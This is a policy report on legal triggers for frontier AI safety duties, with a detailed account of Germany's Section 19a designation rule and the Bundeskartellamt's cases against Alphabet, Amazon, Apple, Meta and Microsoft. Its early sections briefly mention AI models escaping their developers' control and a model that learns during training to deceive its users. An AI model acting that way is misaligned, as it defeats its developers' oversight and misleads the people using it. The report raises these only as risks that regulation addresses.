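# Designating frontier AI developers: Germany's cross-market significance rule as a model for safety duties

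## What does it mean to designate a firm, and why consider it for AI developers?

Designation is a formal decision by a public authority that a named firm, service or model belongs to a class with special duties. Competition authorities use it for the largest digital companies. The European Commission has designated seven firms as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms that has applied since 2023. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, has designated five firms under a national rule in force since 2021. Neither authority first had to prove that a firm had broken the law.

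Lawmakers are now looking for ways to place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Safety duties are legal duties to assess, reduce or report the risk of severe harm from AI, or to submit to outside checks of that risk. These harms include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A company can therefore drop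 out of the group simply because its rivals improve.

### Triggers, duties and liability

Every legal duty has a trigger, meaning the fact or decision that makes it apply to someone, and a content, meaning what that person must do. Lawmakers can choose the two separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a possible statute that covers any company that has trained at least one very large model. Its requirements could concern matters largely unrelated to that model, such as how the company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Conversely, a law could cover companies based on their yearly spending and require them to publish a description of how each of their models should behave.

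Timing limits the choice of trigger. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need, but it learns safety test results only once the model exists, and the model's effects on society only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of academics wrote for the state, points out that a company that discovers after release that a law covers it can hardly go back and follow rules about its training data. Duties that concern training therefore need a trigger that a company can check early.

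An ex ante duty applies before anyone has shown harm or a breach. If a law requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, a developer that skips the test breaks the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. Under liability rules, a developer owes nothing until someone suffers harm and a court decides it must pay.

Proposals often combine safety rules with liability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans from developers and let the state's attorney general seek damages if a failure of care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft now before the US Congress, combines government testing before a model goes into use with liability for unintended actions that models take against third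 parties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some claims for damages in exchange for volunteering for outside oversight.

The case for imposing duties before harm occurs rests on how large the harm could be. Damages cannot undo deaths, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. But a legislature has to write these duties while experts still disagree about which risks are real. Ball and Ramakrishnan see that disagreement as a reason to start with duties that produce evidence, so that policymakers understand the risks better before deciding how strictly to regulate.

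### Thresholds and designations

A company can come under a duty through a threshold or a designation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets come under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. With a designation, a company's duties change only after an authority has made a decision about that company.

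Suppose a company called Norlund trains large AI models, and its country is considering two laws. Under the threshold law, any company that spends more than $1 billion on AI research in a calendar year must publish a safety plan. If Norlund passes that figure in October, the duty applies immediately, before any official has looked at its books, and Norlund is in breach if it publishes no plan. Under the designation law, the duty begins only after the regulator has opened a case, weighed Norlund's spending together with the abilities and reach of its models, heard the company's reply and issued a decision that names it. Norlund can challenge that decision in court. If a cheaper training method later cuts Norlund's spending to $900 million while its models stay as capable, the threshold law stops applying to it the following year, but its designation stands until it expires or the regulator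 withdraws it.

The threshold takes few resources to apply, and a company can tell in advance whether it is covered, but somebody has to notice when a company crosses it. *The California Report* cites experience with an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone determine whether it covers them. A designation removes this doubt by naming the company, but the authority needs staff and time to reach the decision and may have to defend it in court.

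Many laws combine designation with numerical thresholds. The European Commission designates gatekeepers with the help of rebuttable presumptions based on turnover, user numbers and market capitalisation, so a firm that meets the thresholds counts as covered unless it proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for the models it treats as most risky. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission may also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities.

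### The model, its use or the firm

Whichever route a legislature takes, it must also decide what the rule applies to. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe three options: the AI model, how people use it, and the firm that builds it.

A model-level trigger depends on a property of the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, considers several properties that a legal definition could include, among them the technical inputs to training, measured capabilities and the setting in which people use the model. Capability is closely tied to the danger itself, but it is hard to measure during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under strict regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

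Use-based rules apply to particular applications of AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance or similar goods. The bill was so broad that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also come too late for some of the risks that worry safety researchers. A model that has learned during training to deceive people will have that tendency in every use, and its users have little chance of detecting it.

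A firm-level trigger, which some authors call entity-based, depends on a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They favour this kind of trigger mainly because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. But the choice of measure matters a great deal. *The California Report* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI may look like relatively small businesses by head count.

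A legislature can ask for both. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a US federal law that would cover only developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

### Training compute

The 10^26 figure in that proposal is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Third Way compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, while 100,000 such chips running together at full speed would need about twelve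 days.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a given amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and SB 1047 used 10^26. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, gave three reasons for the measure's popularity. Among models of the same type, training compute correlates closely with capability. Regulators can define and check it fairly easily. A high threshold also spares small companies, because training runs on that scale cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But Toner and Fist doubted that compute would be enough on its own. Developers might find methods that need less of it, or count it in creative ways to stay under the threshold, much as some people split large cash transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting rule.

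The measure also leaves out the computation a model performs while people use it, which now accounts for part of what the best systems can do. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime counts training compute, and none attaches an obligation to computation at the time of use. How much this weakens compute thresholds has to be judged from evidence about particular models and companies.

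### What the duties could be

The mildest safety duties concern information. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if a test shows one. ARI's blueprint gives an idea of the detail involved. Each framework would have to cover five areas of risk:

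- weapons of mass destruction and explosives
- offensive hacking
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control over a model

For each area, the developer would state its testing methods, the results that would require it to act, and the point at which it would notify the government. ARI objects that under current state laws, nobody guarantees that a framework is adequate, so its proposal adds minimum federal standards for what frameworks must contain.

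Other duties concern how the company is organised. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, and *The California Report* discusses legal protection for employees who disclose dangers. That protection matters most when the dangerous conduct breaks company policy but no existing law, because many whistleblower statutes do not cover such cases.

Outside checks go further, because an auditor or government examiner can assess both whether a company follows its own framework and whether that framework is adequate. ARI would keep the second judgement permanently with the government, modelled on the standing teams through which the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In the United States, outside audits have so far been arranged by agreement. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to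 hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord behind that promise is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so missing the deadline would not break the law.

Some of the strictest rules limit release or development itself. Hashim and colleagues describe two such bills in Congress. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let officials block a release and require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. ARI prefers an emergency power under which an order to halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who endorse no particular level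 of strictness, place the continuous inspection of nuclear power plants at the strictest end of the scale.

American officials have already restricted releases without any such statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system and objects that the administration has not published its framework. This matters for the choice between triggers because a government that judges developers case by case has great flexibility, but companies cannot know what it expects of them unless the law sets criteria and a right of appeal.

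### Why the German rule draws interest

Section 19a of the German Competition Act, in force since 19 January 2021, gives that kind of judgement a legal form. The Bundeskartellamt first decides that a company is "of paramount significance for competition across markets". In a separate decision, it can then forbid specific practices, such as favouring the company's own products over those of competitors. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), the federal government's report to parliament on the rule, names Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft as the five companies designated so far, each for five years. The Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy* explains that the authority weighs several criteria together, including financial strength, access to data and influence over other businesses, rather than relying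 on a single number. The authority can intervene in markets that the company does not yet dominate, and it does not have to show that the company has already harmed competition. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that the Federal Court of Justice, which hears all appeals under the rule, rejected Apple's appeal in March 2025 and confirmed that an abstract risk is enough. This approach is attractive for AI safety because there are also few frontier developers, and any single measure of them, including compute, can miss the ones that matter.

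Section 19a protects competition, however, and its prohibitions concern how firms treat rivals and customers. The Bundesregierung expects the rule's flexibility to help against abuses of market power in new services that use AI, but the danger that a model might help someone build a weapon is a different problem. This raises two separate questions. Could the Bundeskartellamt use the existing rule to impose safety duties on AI developers? And could a legislature copy the rule's structure, with designation first and specific duties afterwards, into a new safety law?

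## How does Germany decide which firms to designate?

Section 19a(1) allows the Bundeskartellamt to designate a company only if it is active "to a significant extent" on multi-sided markets or networks. Deceptive Design's *Abusive Conduct of Undertakings of Paramount Significance for Competition Across Markets* gives an English version of the text. The authority must also judge whether the company is of paramount significance for competition across markets, considering five listed factors "in particular". A designation lapses five years after it becomes final. The provision sets no numerical threshold for designation, such as a minimum revenue, user count, market share or stock market value.

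The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) has explained many of these terms in rulings on Amazon and Apple. The Apple ruling, *Feststellung der überragenden marktübergreifenden Bedeutung für den Wettbewerb* (2025), also contains many of the facts the authority relied on, so Apple's case is useful for following the test from start to finish.

### The entry condition

A multi-sided market, which the court also calls a platform, brings together at least two different groups of users. Each group benefits when the other grows. The more apps there are for the iPhone, the more people want one, and the more people own an iPhone, the more developers want to write apps for it. Economists call this an indirect network effect. Growth makes a platform more attractive, which can lead to further growth.

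According to the Bundesgerichtshof, it is enough if the platform directs one group's attention to the other or makes it technically possible for them to interact, even if the two groups buy nothing from each other there. The condition therefore covers social networks, advertising-funded media, games consoles and credit card systems as well as online marketplaces. Search engines qualify too. The law firm Fieldfisher reports in *Federal Cartel Office classifies Alphabet/Google as company with paramount significance across markets* that the authority regarded general search as a multi-sided market when it designated Google's parent company.

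The words "to a significant extent" exclude companies for which the platform is a minor sideline, and companies whose platform is unimportant next to those of their rivals. Apple argued that it was a hardware business, since more than 80% of its revenue came from selling devices. Its direct revenue from the App Store was less than 10% of the group's total. The Bundeskartellamt looked beyond these shares because every iPhone comes with Apple's operating system and App Store, so buyers pay for both as part of the price of the phone, and the phone would be much less attractive without the apps. Apple's platform was also important next to those of its rivals, since iOS and Google's Android together run more than 99% of the world's smartphones, and iOS alone runs more than a quarter.

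The authority can make these comparisons without first defining a market, that is, deciding exactly which products compete with each other. In ordinary dominance cases, companies often dispute that question more than any other.

### The five factors

The list begins with a dominant position on one or more markets. Dominance has its usual meaning in German competition law, which presumes it once a firm has 40% of a market. Apple's share of the German smartphone market was above that level by revenue but not by units sold. From the start of 2019 to September 2021, Apple sold between 20% and 35% of the smartphones bought in Germany, fewer than Samsung, but took between 45% and 60% of the revenue. Apple objected to any use of revenue shares. The court thought Apple might dominate the German markets for smartphones and tablets, but it left the question open and confirmed the designation based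 on the other four factors.

The next factor is financial strength or access to other resources. Financial strength includes cash flow, liquid assets, profit, revenue, access to credit and past investment. In its 2022 financial year, Apple had revenue of $394.3 billion, a profit of almost $95 billion and about $183 billion in liquid assets. Among its other resources, the authority counted 150,000 employees, one of the world's most valuable brands and roughly a billion users. The authority has to show only what a company's wealth makes possible, not that the company has used it against rivals. In 2014, for example, Apple paid $3.2 billion for the headphone maker Beats Electronics and the streaming service Beats Music, which had 88,000 paying subscribers. Apple built Apple Music on these purchases, and by June 2020 the service had 72 million subscribers.

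Vertical integration and activity on related markets form a single factor. A vertically integrated company controls several successive stages of making and selling a product. Apple develops its own processors, devices and operating systems. It also runs its phones' app store and more than 500 shops that sell its devices. Its products also complement each other, since an Apple Watch works fully only with an iPhone. Such links make it easier for a company to steer customers towards its other products. Fewer than 10% of Apple's users had changed the default browser on their iPhone or iPad.

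Access to data relevant for competition proved harder to judge. Apple argued that it deliberately limits what data it can see. Much of its users' personal data stays on the device or in encrypted cloud storage, and only 10% to 20% of device owners agree to send Apple analytical data. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted part of this argument, holding that potential access is not enough and that a company must be able, in fact and in law, to collect and use the data. Even under this narrower test, it found Apple's access broad and deep.

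The remaining factor is how much other businesses depend on the company to reach their suppliers or customers, and how much influence this gives the company over them. Until 2024, the App Store was the only source of third-party apps for iPhone owners. Developers had to accept Apple's guidelines, and most paid an annual fee of $99 or $299. They also had to sell digital goods through Apple's payment system, and Apple kept 15% or 30% of each sale. In 2020, the apps and services available in the store generated more than $640 billion in sales.

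### Weighing the factors

None of the five factors is required or has a fixed weight, and the words "in particular" allow the authority to consider others. All of them bear on whether the company's size, resources and strategic position enable it to exert considerable influence on other firms' business, or to keep expanding its own business into new markets. The Bundesgerichtshof formulated this question when it upheld Amazon's designation in *Beschluss KVB 56/22* (2024).

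The provision targets the possible misuse of economic power to the disadvantage of others, so the authority has to explain how each factor affects competition and the company's ability to expand. Wealth or size alone does not settle whether a company is designated. The authority's decisions average 250 pages, according to the German government. It also has some discretion, because under the law it "may" designate a company that meets the test.

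### Why the legislature wanted open criteria

Section 19a was part of the tenth amendment to the German Competition Act, which the legislature passed largely to deal with digital markets. Network effects and large stores of data tend to concentrate these markets among a few firms, whose positions then become hard to challenge. The legislature wanted the Bundeskartellamt to intervene before that happened.

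The government described the danger of "tipping" in most detail in its 2020 bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/23492*. A market with strong network effects and several suppliers tips when it turns into a monopoly or something close to one. The government considered this change practically irreversible. It was concerned about companies that cause tipping by obstructing rivals, for instance by making it hard for customers to use several platforms at once or to switch between them, but it saw no problem where a market tips because one supplier has the better product. In 2019, the Bundeskartellamt had already concluded that social networks were a market prone to tipping and that Facebook had emerged as a monopolist or near-monopolist.

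This account of tipping comes from the bill's reasons for a neighbouring provision, Section 20(3a), which lets competition authorities stop such obstruction before a firm becomes dominant. Even that provision applies only to firms that already have superior market power. The government did not go further because officials can hardly predict which of several firms will win when a market is only beginning to tip, and because early intervention could hurt small companies whose growth puts pressure on the large ones.

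Companies can also use their power in one market to gain power in another, which is known as leveraging. A company that dominates search, phones or office software can use its customers, data and money to enter a market where it has no position yet. The old rules against abuse of dominance did not handle this well because the company might not dominate the second market until competition had already been harmed. Meta, for example, had planned to require a Facebook account from every user of its Quest 2 virtual reality headset. That would have tied buyers in a young market to a service already strong in an older one.

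These aims help explain why the legislature did not simply set a market-share threshold. Market share measures a company's position in a market it has already entered, but the legislature wanted to identify companies that could do harm in markets they did not yet dominate. It expected the authority to designate only a few companies, and the federal government regards the small number of designations as evidence that the rule has worked as planned.

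The digital industry association Bitkom objected to the amendment while it was still being drafted. Its *Stellungnahme zur 10. GWB-Novelle* (2020) noted that the proposed wording apparently did not require a finding of dominance, although the accompanying explanation suggested otherwise. The association saw a risk that the authority would control companies below the threshold that had previously limited its powers. Some Bitkom members feared that the authority could prohibit neutral or even beneficial conduct and so hold back innovation. The legislature nevertheless made dominance one factor among five. *Durchsetzung des § 19a GWB* (Stöhr and Mendelsohn, 2024) describes the resulting designation as a new criterion of power in German law.

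### The designations so far

The Bundeskartellamt designated Alphabet in December 2021, Meta and Amazon in 2022, Apple in April 2023 and Microsoft in September 2024. It based each decision on the same five factors, but the facts differed a good deal from firm to firm.

Alphabet's dominance was easy to establish, since the Bundeskartellamt (2022) put Google's share of general search in Germany at more than 80%. The authority also considered what Google could do with that position. Other companies need Search, YouTube, Android, the Play Store or Google's advertising services to reach their customers, and Google sets the rules for all of them. The authority compared these services to infrastructure. Google also collects data across its services, and partly across devices, and can use the same data to sell advertising, improve an existing product or start a new one. The authority treated the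 Google brand as a resource that the company can reuse in the same way. It took Alphabet's market capitalisation, one of the highest in the world, as a sign of financial strength.

The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2021* (2022) describes the Google decision as an assessment of structure, especially of the company's neighbouring and vertically related activities. The law firm Hausfeld similarly explains in *German Federal Cartel Office subjects Google as ‘undertaking of paramount significance...’* that the authority examined how Google's services reinforce each other, including how advertising revenue pays for expansion into adjacent markets. It could have gone through the markets one at a time, using the many existing findings of dominance. Google did not appeal, although it declined to endorse all of the authority's facts and conclusions.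 By Hausfeld's calculation, the designation expires on 4 January 2027, so the authority will need a new decision to keep Alphabet under the rule.

Meta and Amazon also run platforms. Meta's social networks connect users with advertisers, and Amazon's marketplace connects shoppers with sellers, with whom Amazon also competes. Meta accepted its designation, while Amazon appealed and lost in April 2024.

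Unlike the others, Microsoft is strong mainly with business customers. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024), Windows has dominated the market for PC operating systems for many years. Microsoft also has very strong positions in server operating systems and office software, and it and Amazon are the two leaders in cloud computing. Developers of business software depend on compatibility with Microsoft's products, and many of them also compete with Microsoft. The authority cited the video conferencing program Teams as evidence that Microsoft can enter a new market and quickly become strong there. It also mentioned Xbox in gaming and LinkedIn in professional networking.

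### AI in the decisions

The Bundeskartellamt's announcement about Alphabet does not mention AI. The authority published it in January 2022, more than ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its later decision on Microsoft, the authority included AI in its reasoning.

The Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft also had a leading position in AI. Microsoft had built its own assistant, Copilot, into many of its products, and it had used its strength in cloud computing to form partnerships with innovative AI companies such as OpenAI. It could sell these companies' models as services on its Azure cloud platform and integrate them into its own software. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called the cloud and AI key technologies in which Microsoft had consolidated its position through its own products and through cooperation.

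The Bundeskartellamt had already reviewed the same partnership under merger control rules. In November 2023, it announced in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that the companies had not needed to notify Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI as a merger. For the designation, the authority could take the partnership into account without asking whether it amounted to a takeover, because Section 19a(1) concerns a company's resources and position, however it obtained them.

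The designation covers all of Microsoft, including its AI products. When the authority announced it, Microsoft's obligations under the Digital Markets Act applied only to Windows and LinkedIn. The designation does not extend to Microsoft's partner OpenAI. OpenAI's models were part of the evidence of Microsoft's power, but the authority made no finding about OpenAI's own significance.

### Vagueness and overlap

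Because the criteria are open, a company cannot look up whether the rule covers it, and two careful officials could weigh the same facts differently. Apple argued that Section 19a, as the Bundeskartellamt interprets it, violates the constitutional principle that laws must be sufficiently definite, but its appeal failed.

The factors also overlap. Apple's purchases of chip businesses, including P.A. Semiconductor in 2008 and Intel's smartphone modem unit in 2019, counted as a sign of financial strength because Apple could afford them, and again under vertical integration because Apple now makes more of its own components. The App Store helped to satisfy the entry condition, then appeared again under both vertical integration and access for third parties. So when the court found that Apple met at least four of the five factors to a high degree, it was not relying on four independent pieces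 of evidence. The overlap would be more damaging in a points system, where it would inflate the score, but it still makes the number of factors a company meets a poor guide to how strong the case against it is. A defender of the rule can answer that the authority is looking for businesses whose advantages reinforce each other, so the same asset ought to matter in several ways.

Others have complained that the assessment is unnecessary. Hausfeld, which represents complainants against Google, thought the Alphabet decision declared "the rather obvious" and regretted that it took a year. It would have preferred automatic prohibitions. If a company's significance is obvious, a threshold could establish it in a day.

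The usual argument for open criteria is that fixed numbers miss unusual cases. The German government contrasts the fairly rigid Digital Markets Act with the more adaptable German rule, but its argument mostly concerns the second stage, when specific practices are prohibited. Apple's figures make a better case for open criteria at the first stage, designation. If the law had required a 40% share of smartphones sold, Apple would have escaped designation, although it took a larger share of the revenue than any other company. If the law had required platforms to bring in a fifth of a company's revenue, Apple could have pointed to the small direct income from its App Store. A legislature setting thresholds in advance might well have chosen the wrong ones.

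The designations themselves provide weaker support for open criteria. All five companies are also gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which relies heavily on numerical presumptions, so Germany's open criteria have not yet caught a company that the European system missed. The European list also includes Booking and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. All five German proceedings ended in designation, and each concerned one of the largest technology companies in the world. Nobody yet knows how the Bundeskartellamt would weigh a company that is strong on some factors and weak on others. Open criteria should be most useful in such cases, but their vagueness would also do the most harm there.

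The government sees no need to change them. Its bill for the next amendment, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would remove from Section 19a only the paragraph that required the government to report on experience with the rule.

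## What can Germany require of a designated firm, and how long does it take?

Designation alone does not forbid anything. If the Bundeskartellamt wants a designated firm to change its behaviour, it has to open a further case under Section 19a(2), show that a specific practice matches an entry on the statute's list, and issue an order against it. Until then, Section 19a does not stop the firm from continuing the practice, although the ordinary rules against abuse of dominance still apply. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, duties apply directly to a gatekeeper's designated services, and the company has to implement them on its own initiative, as the Bundesregierung explains.

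### From designation to order

In a second-stage case, the authority usually begins by questioning the firm, its customers and its rivals. If the answers support its suspicion, it sends the firm a preliminary legal assessment, also called a statement of objections, and the firm can reply or propose changes. The authority can then prohibit the practice, or end the case by accepting the firm's proposals and declaring them binding. Its powers in section 19a(2) cases come from the general part of the Competition Act, which also lets it order interim measures in urgent cases.

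The burden of proof differs from that in an ordinary abuse case. In the English text published by Deceptive Design, the authority may not prohibit a practice that is objectively justified, but the firm has to demonstrate and prove the justification. Suppose a designated phone maker installs only its own browser and argues that this protects users from malicious software. The authority has to show that the phone maker does this and that the list covers it, while the phone maker has to show that security requires it. If the evidence on security remains unclear, the authority can prohibit the practice.

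The law allows the authority to issue both decisions together, but so far it has issued them separately. It does not have to wait for the courts between the two. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Amazon*, the authority designated Amazon in July 2022 and extended two existing abuse cases to Section 19a that November, while Amazon's appeal against the designation was still pending.

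### The list of practices

The statute lists seven types of practice and gives examples for five. The authority may go beyond the examples but cannot add an eighth type.

Two entries protect other businesses' access to customers. The authority can stop a firm from favouring its own offers where the firm controls how people find products, for instance by putting its own shopping service at the top of search results or installing only its own apps on a phone. It can also stop a firm from obstructing businesses that need the firm to reach buyers, for example if a marketplace operator makes it harder for sellers to advertise elsewhere or sell through their own shops.

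Two more entries deal with expansion into new markets. The authority can intervene when a firm ties one product to another and so impedes competitors in a market that it does not dominate but where it can grow rapidly. It can also act when a firm raises barriers to entry by processing data. For example, a firm might make a service conditional on users letting it combine their data with data from its other services, without giving them enough choice over whether, how and for what purpose it does so. It might also use data supplied by business customers for its own purposes.

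The remaining entries cover a firm's dealings with other companies. They let the authority act against a firm that refuses to make its products work with others or to let data move elsewhere. They also cover a firm that tells business customers too little about the service they pay for, such as an advertising platform whose clients cannot check how well their advertisements did. A firm also may not demand disproportionate benefits for handling another company's offers, such as data or rights it does not need to display them.

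The entries differ in how much the authority has to prove. When a firm refuses interoperability, the authority must show that the refusal impedes competition. When a firm processes data, the authority must show that this obstructs other companies or makes market entry appreciably harder. The entry on firms favouring their own offers mentions no such effect.

### Google's data, cars and maps

By April 2026 the Bundeskartellamt had taken up seven second-stage cases, opening four under the new rule and extending three older ones to include it. Only three of the seven were completely finished. All three concerned Alphabet and ended with the company changing its conduct rather than with a prohibition. The smallest dealt with Google News Showcase, a product that displays publishers' articles. Google adjusted its plans and its contracts with publishers.

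A larger case concerned the way Google combines personal data from its services. The Bundeskartellamt objected that users had too little choice. Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data across services. Google's commitments, which became binding in 2023, essentially extend this duty to services that the Act does not cover. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google* puts the number of additional services at more than 25, including Gmail, Google News, Contacts and Google TV. Search, YouTube, Android and Chrome were already under the European rules. The Commission could not have achieved this extension with its existing designation.

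The third case was about software for cars. Google licensed Google Maps, its Play Store and Google Assistant for vehicle screens only as a package called Google Automotive Services, so carmakers that wanted the popular maps had to take the other two as well. The authority also looked at Google Maps Platform, which supplies maps and location data to businesses such as delivery companies, retailers and makers of hiking apps. Google restricted how these customers could combine its maps with those of other providers, especially when displaying points of interest such as shops and sights.

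The case took almost three years. The Bundeskartellamt opened it in June 2022 (*Proceeding against Google for possible anti-competitive restrictions of map services*). A year later, it announced that it intended to prohibit several of Google's practices (*Statement of objections issued against various of Google’s practices*, 2023). Google then proposed solutions, and in December 2023 the authority asked carmakers and competitors for their opinion (*Google Automotive Services proceeding*, 2023). Google's commitments became binding sixteen months later, in April 2025. Google now has to license the services for cars individually, and it has dropped the restrictions on combining its maps with those of others.

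The Bundesregierung presents the car case as a success that came just in time to prevent the market from tipping. Seven months after that assessment, the authority was again examining how Google sells maps to carmakers. Hesse (2026), in *Bundeskartellamt prüft Googles Kartendienste für Autos*, reports that the new inquiry concerns the Google Automotive SDK, a recent software package that combines map data, place search, navigation and live traffic information. The authority wants to know whether Google sells these functions only as a bundle, whether Google Maps Platform is an equivalent source for carmakers that want just one of them, and whether technical limits make it harder to combine them with rival services. Google has announced a reorganised offer, the Geo Cloud Automotive Program, and the authority is asking carmakers and competitors whether it is enough. The authority has not found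 a violation, and the inquiry covers possible restrictions beyond those that Google gave up in 2025. Even so, Google's commitment on one product did not prevent a new inquiry after it released another.

### Meta's headsets

The earliest case concerned Meta's requirement that Quest 2 headset users have a Facebook account, and the Bundeskartellamt originally opened it under the ordinary abuse rules. Meta responded by letting people set up a separate Meta account, which users outside Germany can now do too. The Bundeskartellamt then raised no objection to the sale of the headsets in Germany. It has kept the right to monitor how Meta presents the choice to users, so the Bundesregierung describes the case as closed "im Kern" (in substance).

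This was probably the quickest way for a designated firm to resolve a dispute, and Meta had a reason to take it because it wanted to sell a new product in a large market. A firm that already earns money from the disputed practice gains more from delay.

### Amazon's price controls

The Bundeskartellamt has issued one second-stage prohibition so far, against Amazon on 5 February 2026. Independent sellers compete with Amazon and account for about 60% of the goods sold on amazon.de. They set their own prices, bear the commercial risk and commonly pay Amazon a commission of around 15%, plus charges if they use its storage and shipping.

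Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* describes how Amazon limited these sellers' prices. Amazon removed an offer if its systems classified the price as a mistake. If they classified the price as excessive or uncompetitive, the offer could not become the Featured Offer, which Amazon displays prominently to shoppers, and might also be harder to find in search. Amazon identified uncompetitive prices by comparing them with prices in other online shops on an internal list. It then showed the seller a price it would accept, but did not disclose its criteria.

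In June 2025 the Bundeskartellamt (2025) sent Amazon its preliminary view that the price caps were probably illegal. It based its final decision on two concerns. Amazon could steer prices across its marketplace and use this power against other online retailers, and sellers might have to accept prices that did not cover their costs, including Amazon's fees. The authority suggested that Amazon could keep prices low by reducing those fees.

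Amazon may now influence sellers' prices only in exceptional cases such as price gouging, and under guidelines from the authority. Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026) points out that the authority's press release did not explain when a price counts as excessive. Amazon also has to surrender almost €59 million, which represents the economic benefit it drew from the practice, although several commentators call it a fine. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) notes that the authority had never before used its power to recover such benefits, which a 2023 reform made easier to apply.

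The Bundeskartellamt relied on Section 19a and also found that Amazon had breached the general German and European rules on abuse of dominance, which bind dominant firms without any prior order. The second finding probably matters for the €59 million, because Section 19a(2) makes conduct illegal only once the authority has prohibited it. Under that section alone, there would be little past wrongdoing from which Amazon could have profited.

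Wolters Kluwer doubts that shoppers will benefit, since without the caps the marketplace may give more prominence to more expensive offers. It also questions the claim that the caps push sellers into losses. Sellers in Germany lose money on about a fifth of their products, but often because the goods sell badly, they are introducing a new product at a low price, or they have miscalculated. Amazon can raise these objections to the merits of the order in court. Leaders League's *Amazon ordered to repay €59 million by German regulator* (2026) reported that the company had announced an appeal.

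### Cases still open

Apple's case concerns its privacy rule, in force since 2021, that apps on its devices must ask for permission before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. The Bundeskartellamt suspects that Apple applies a looser standard to itself, because its definition of tracking leaves out data that Apple combines from its own services. Rival apps funded by advertising then have to show a request that Apple's apps can avoid. The authority opened the case in June 2022 and has sent Apple its preliminary assessment, but it had not reached a decision after four years. *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026) lists the case among the central matters in the authority's annual report for 2025/26.

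The other open case also involves Amazon. The authority is examining agreements with brand manufacturers that determine which retailers may sell branded goods on the marketplace, a practice known as brand gating. It extended this case and the price case to Section 19a on the same day in November 2022.

### How long it takes

The speed of these proceedings matters a great deal for the argument in favour of Section 19a. The Bundesregierung concedes that the Bundeskartellamt could prohibit many of the same practices under the ordinary abuse rules. It defends the special rule as "Fast-Track-Kartellrecht", competition law on a fast track, because a market may tip irreversibly while an ordinary case is still in progress. Its report to parliament of April 2026 gives these durations:

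| Proceeding | Duration |
|---|---|
| Designation, average of five | under 1 year 3 months |
| Slowest designation | under 1 year 10 months |
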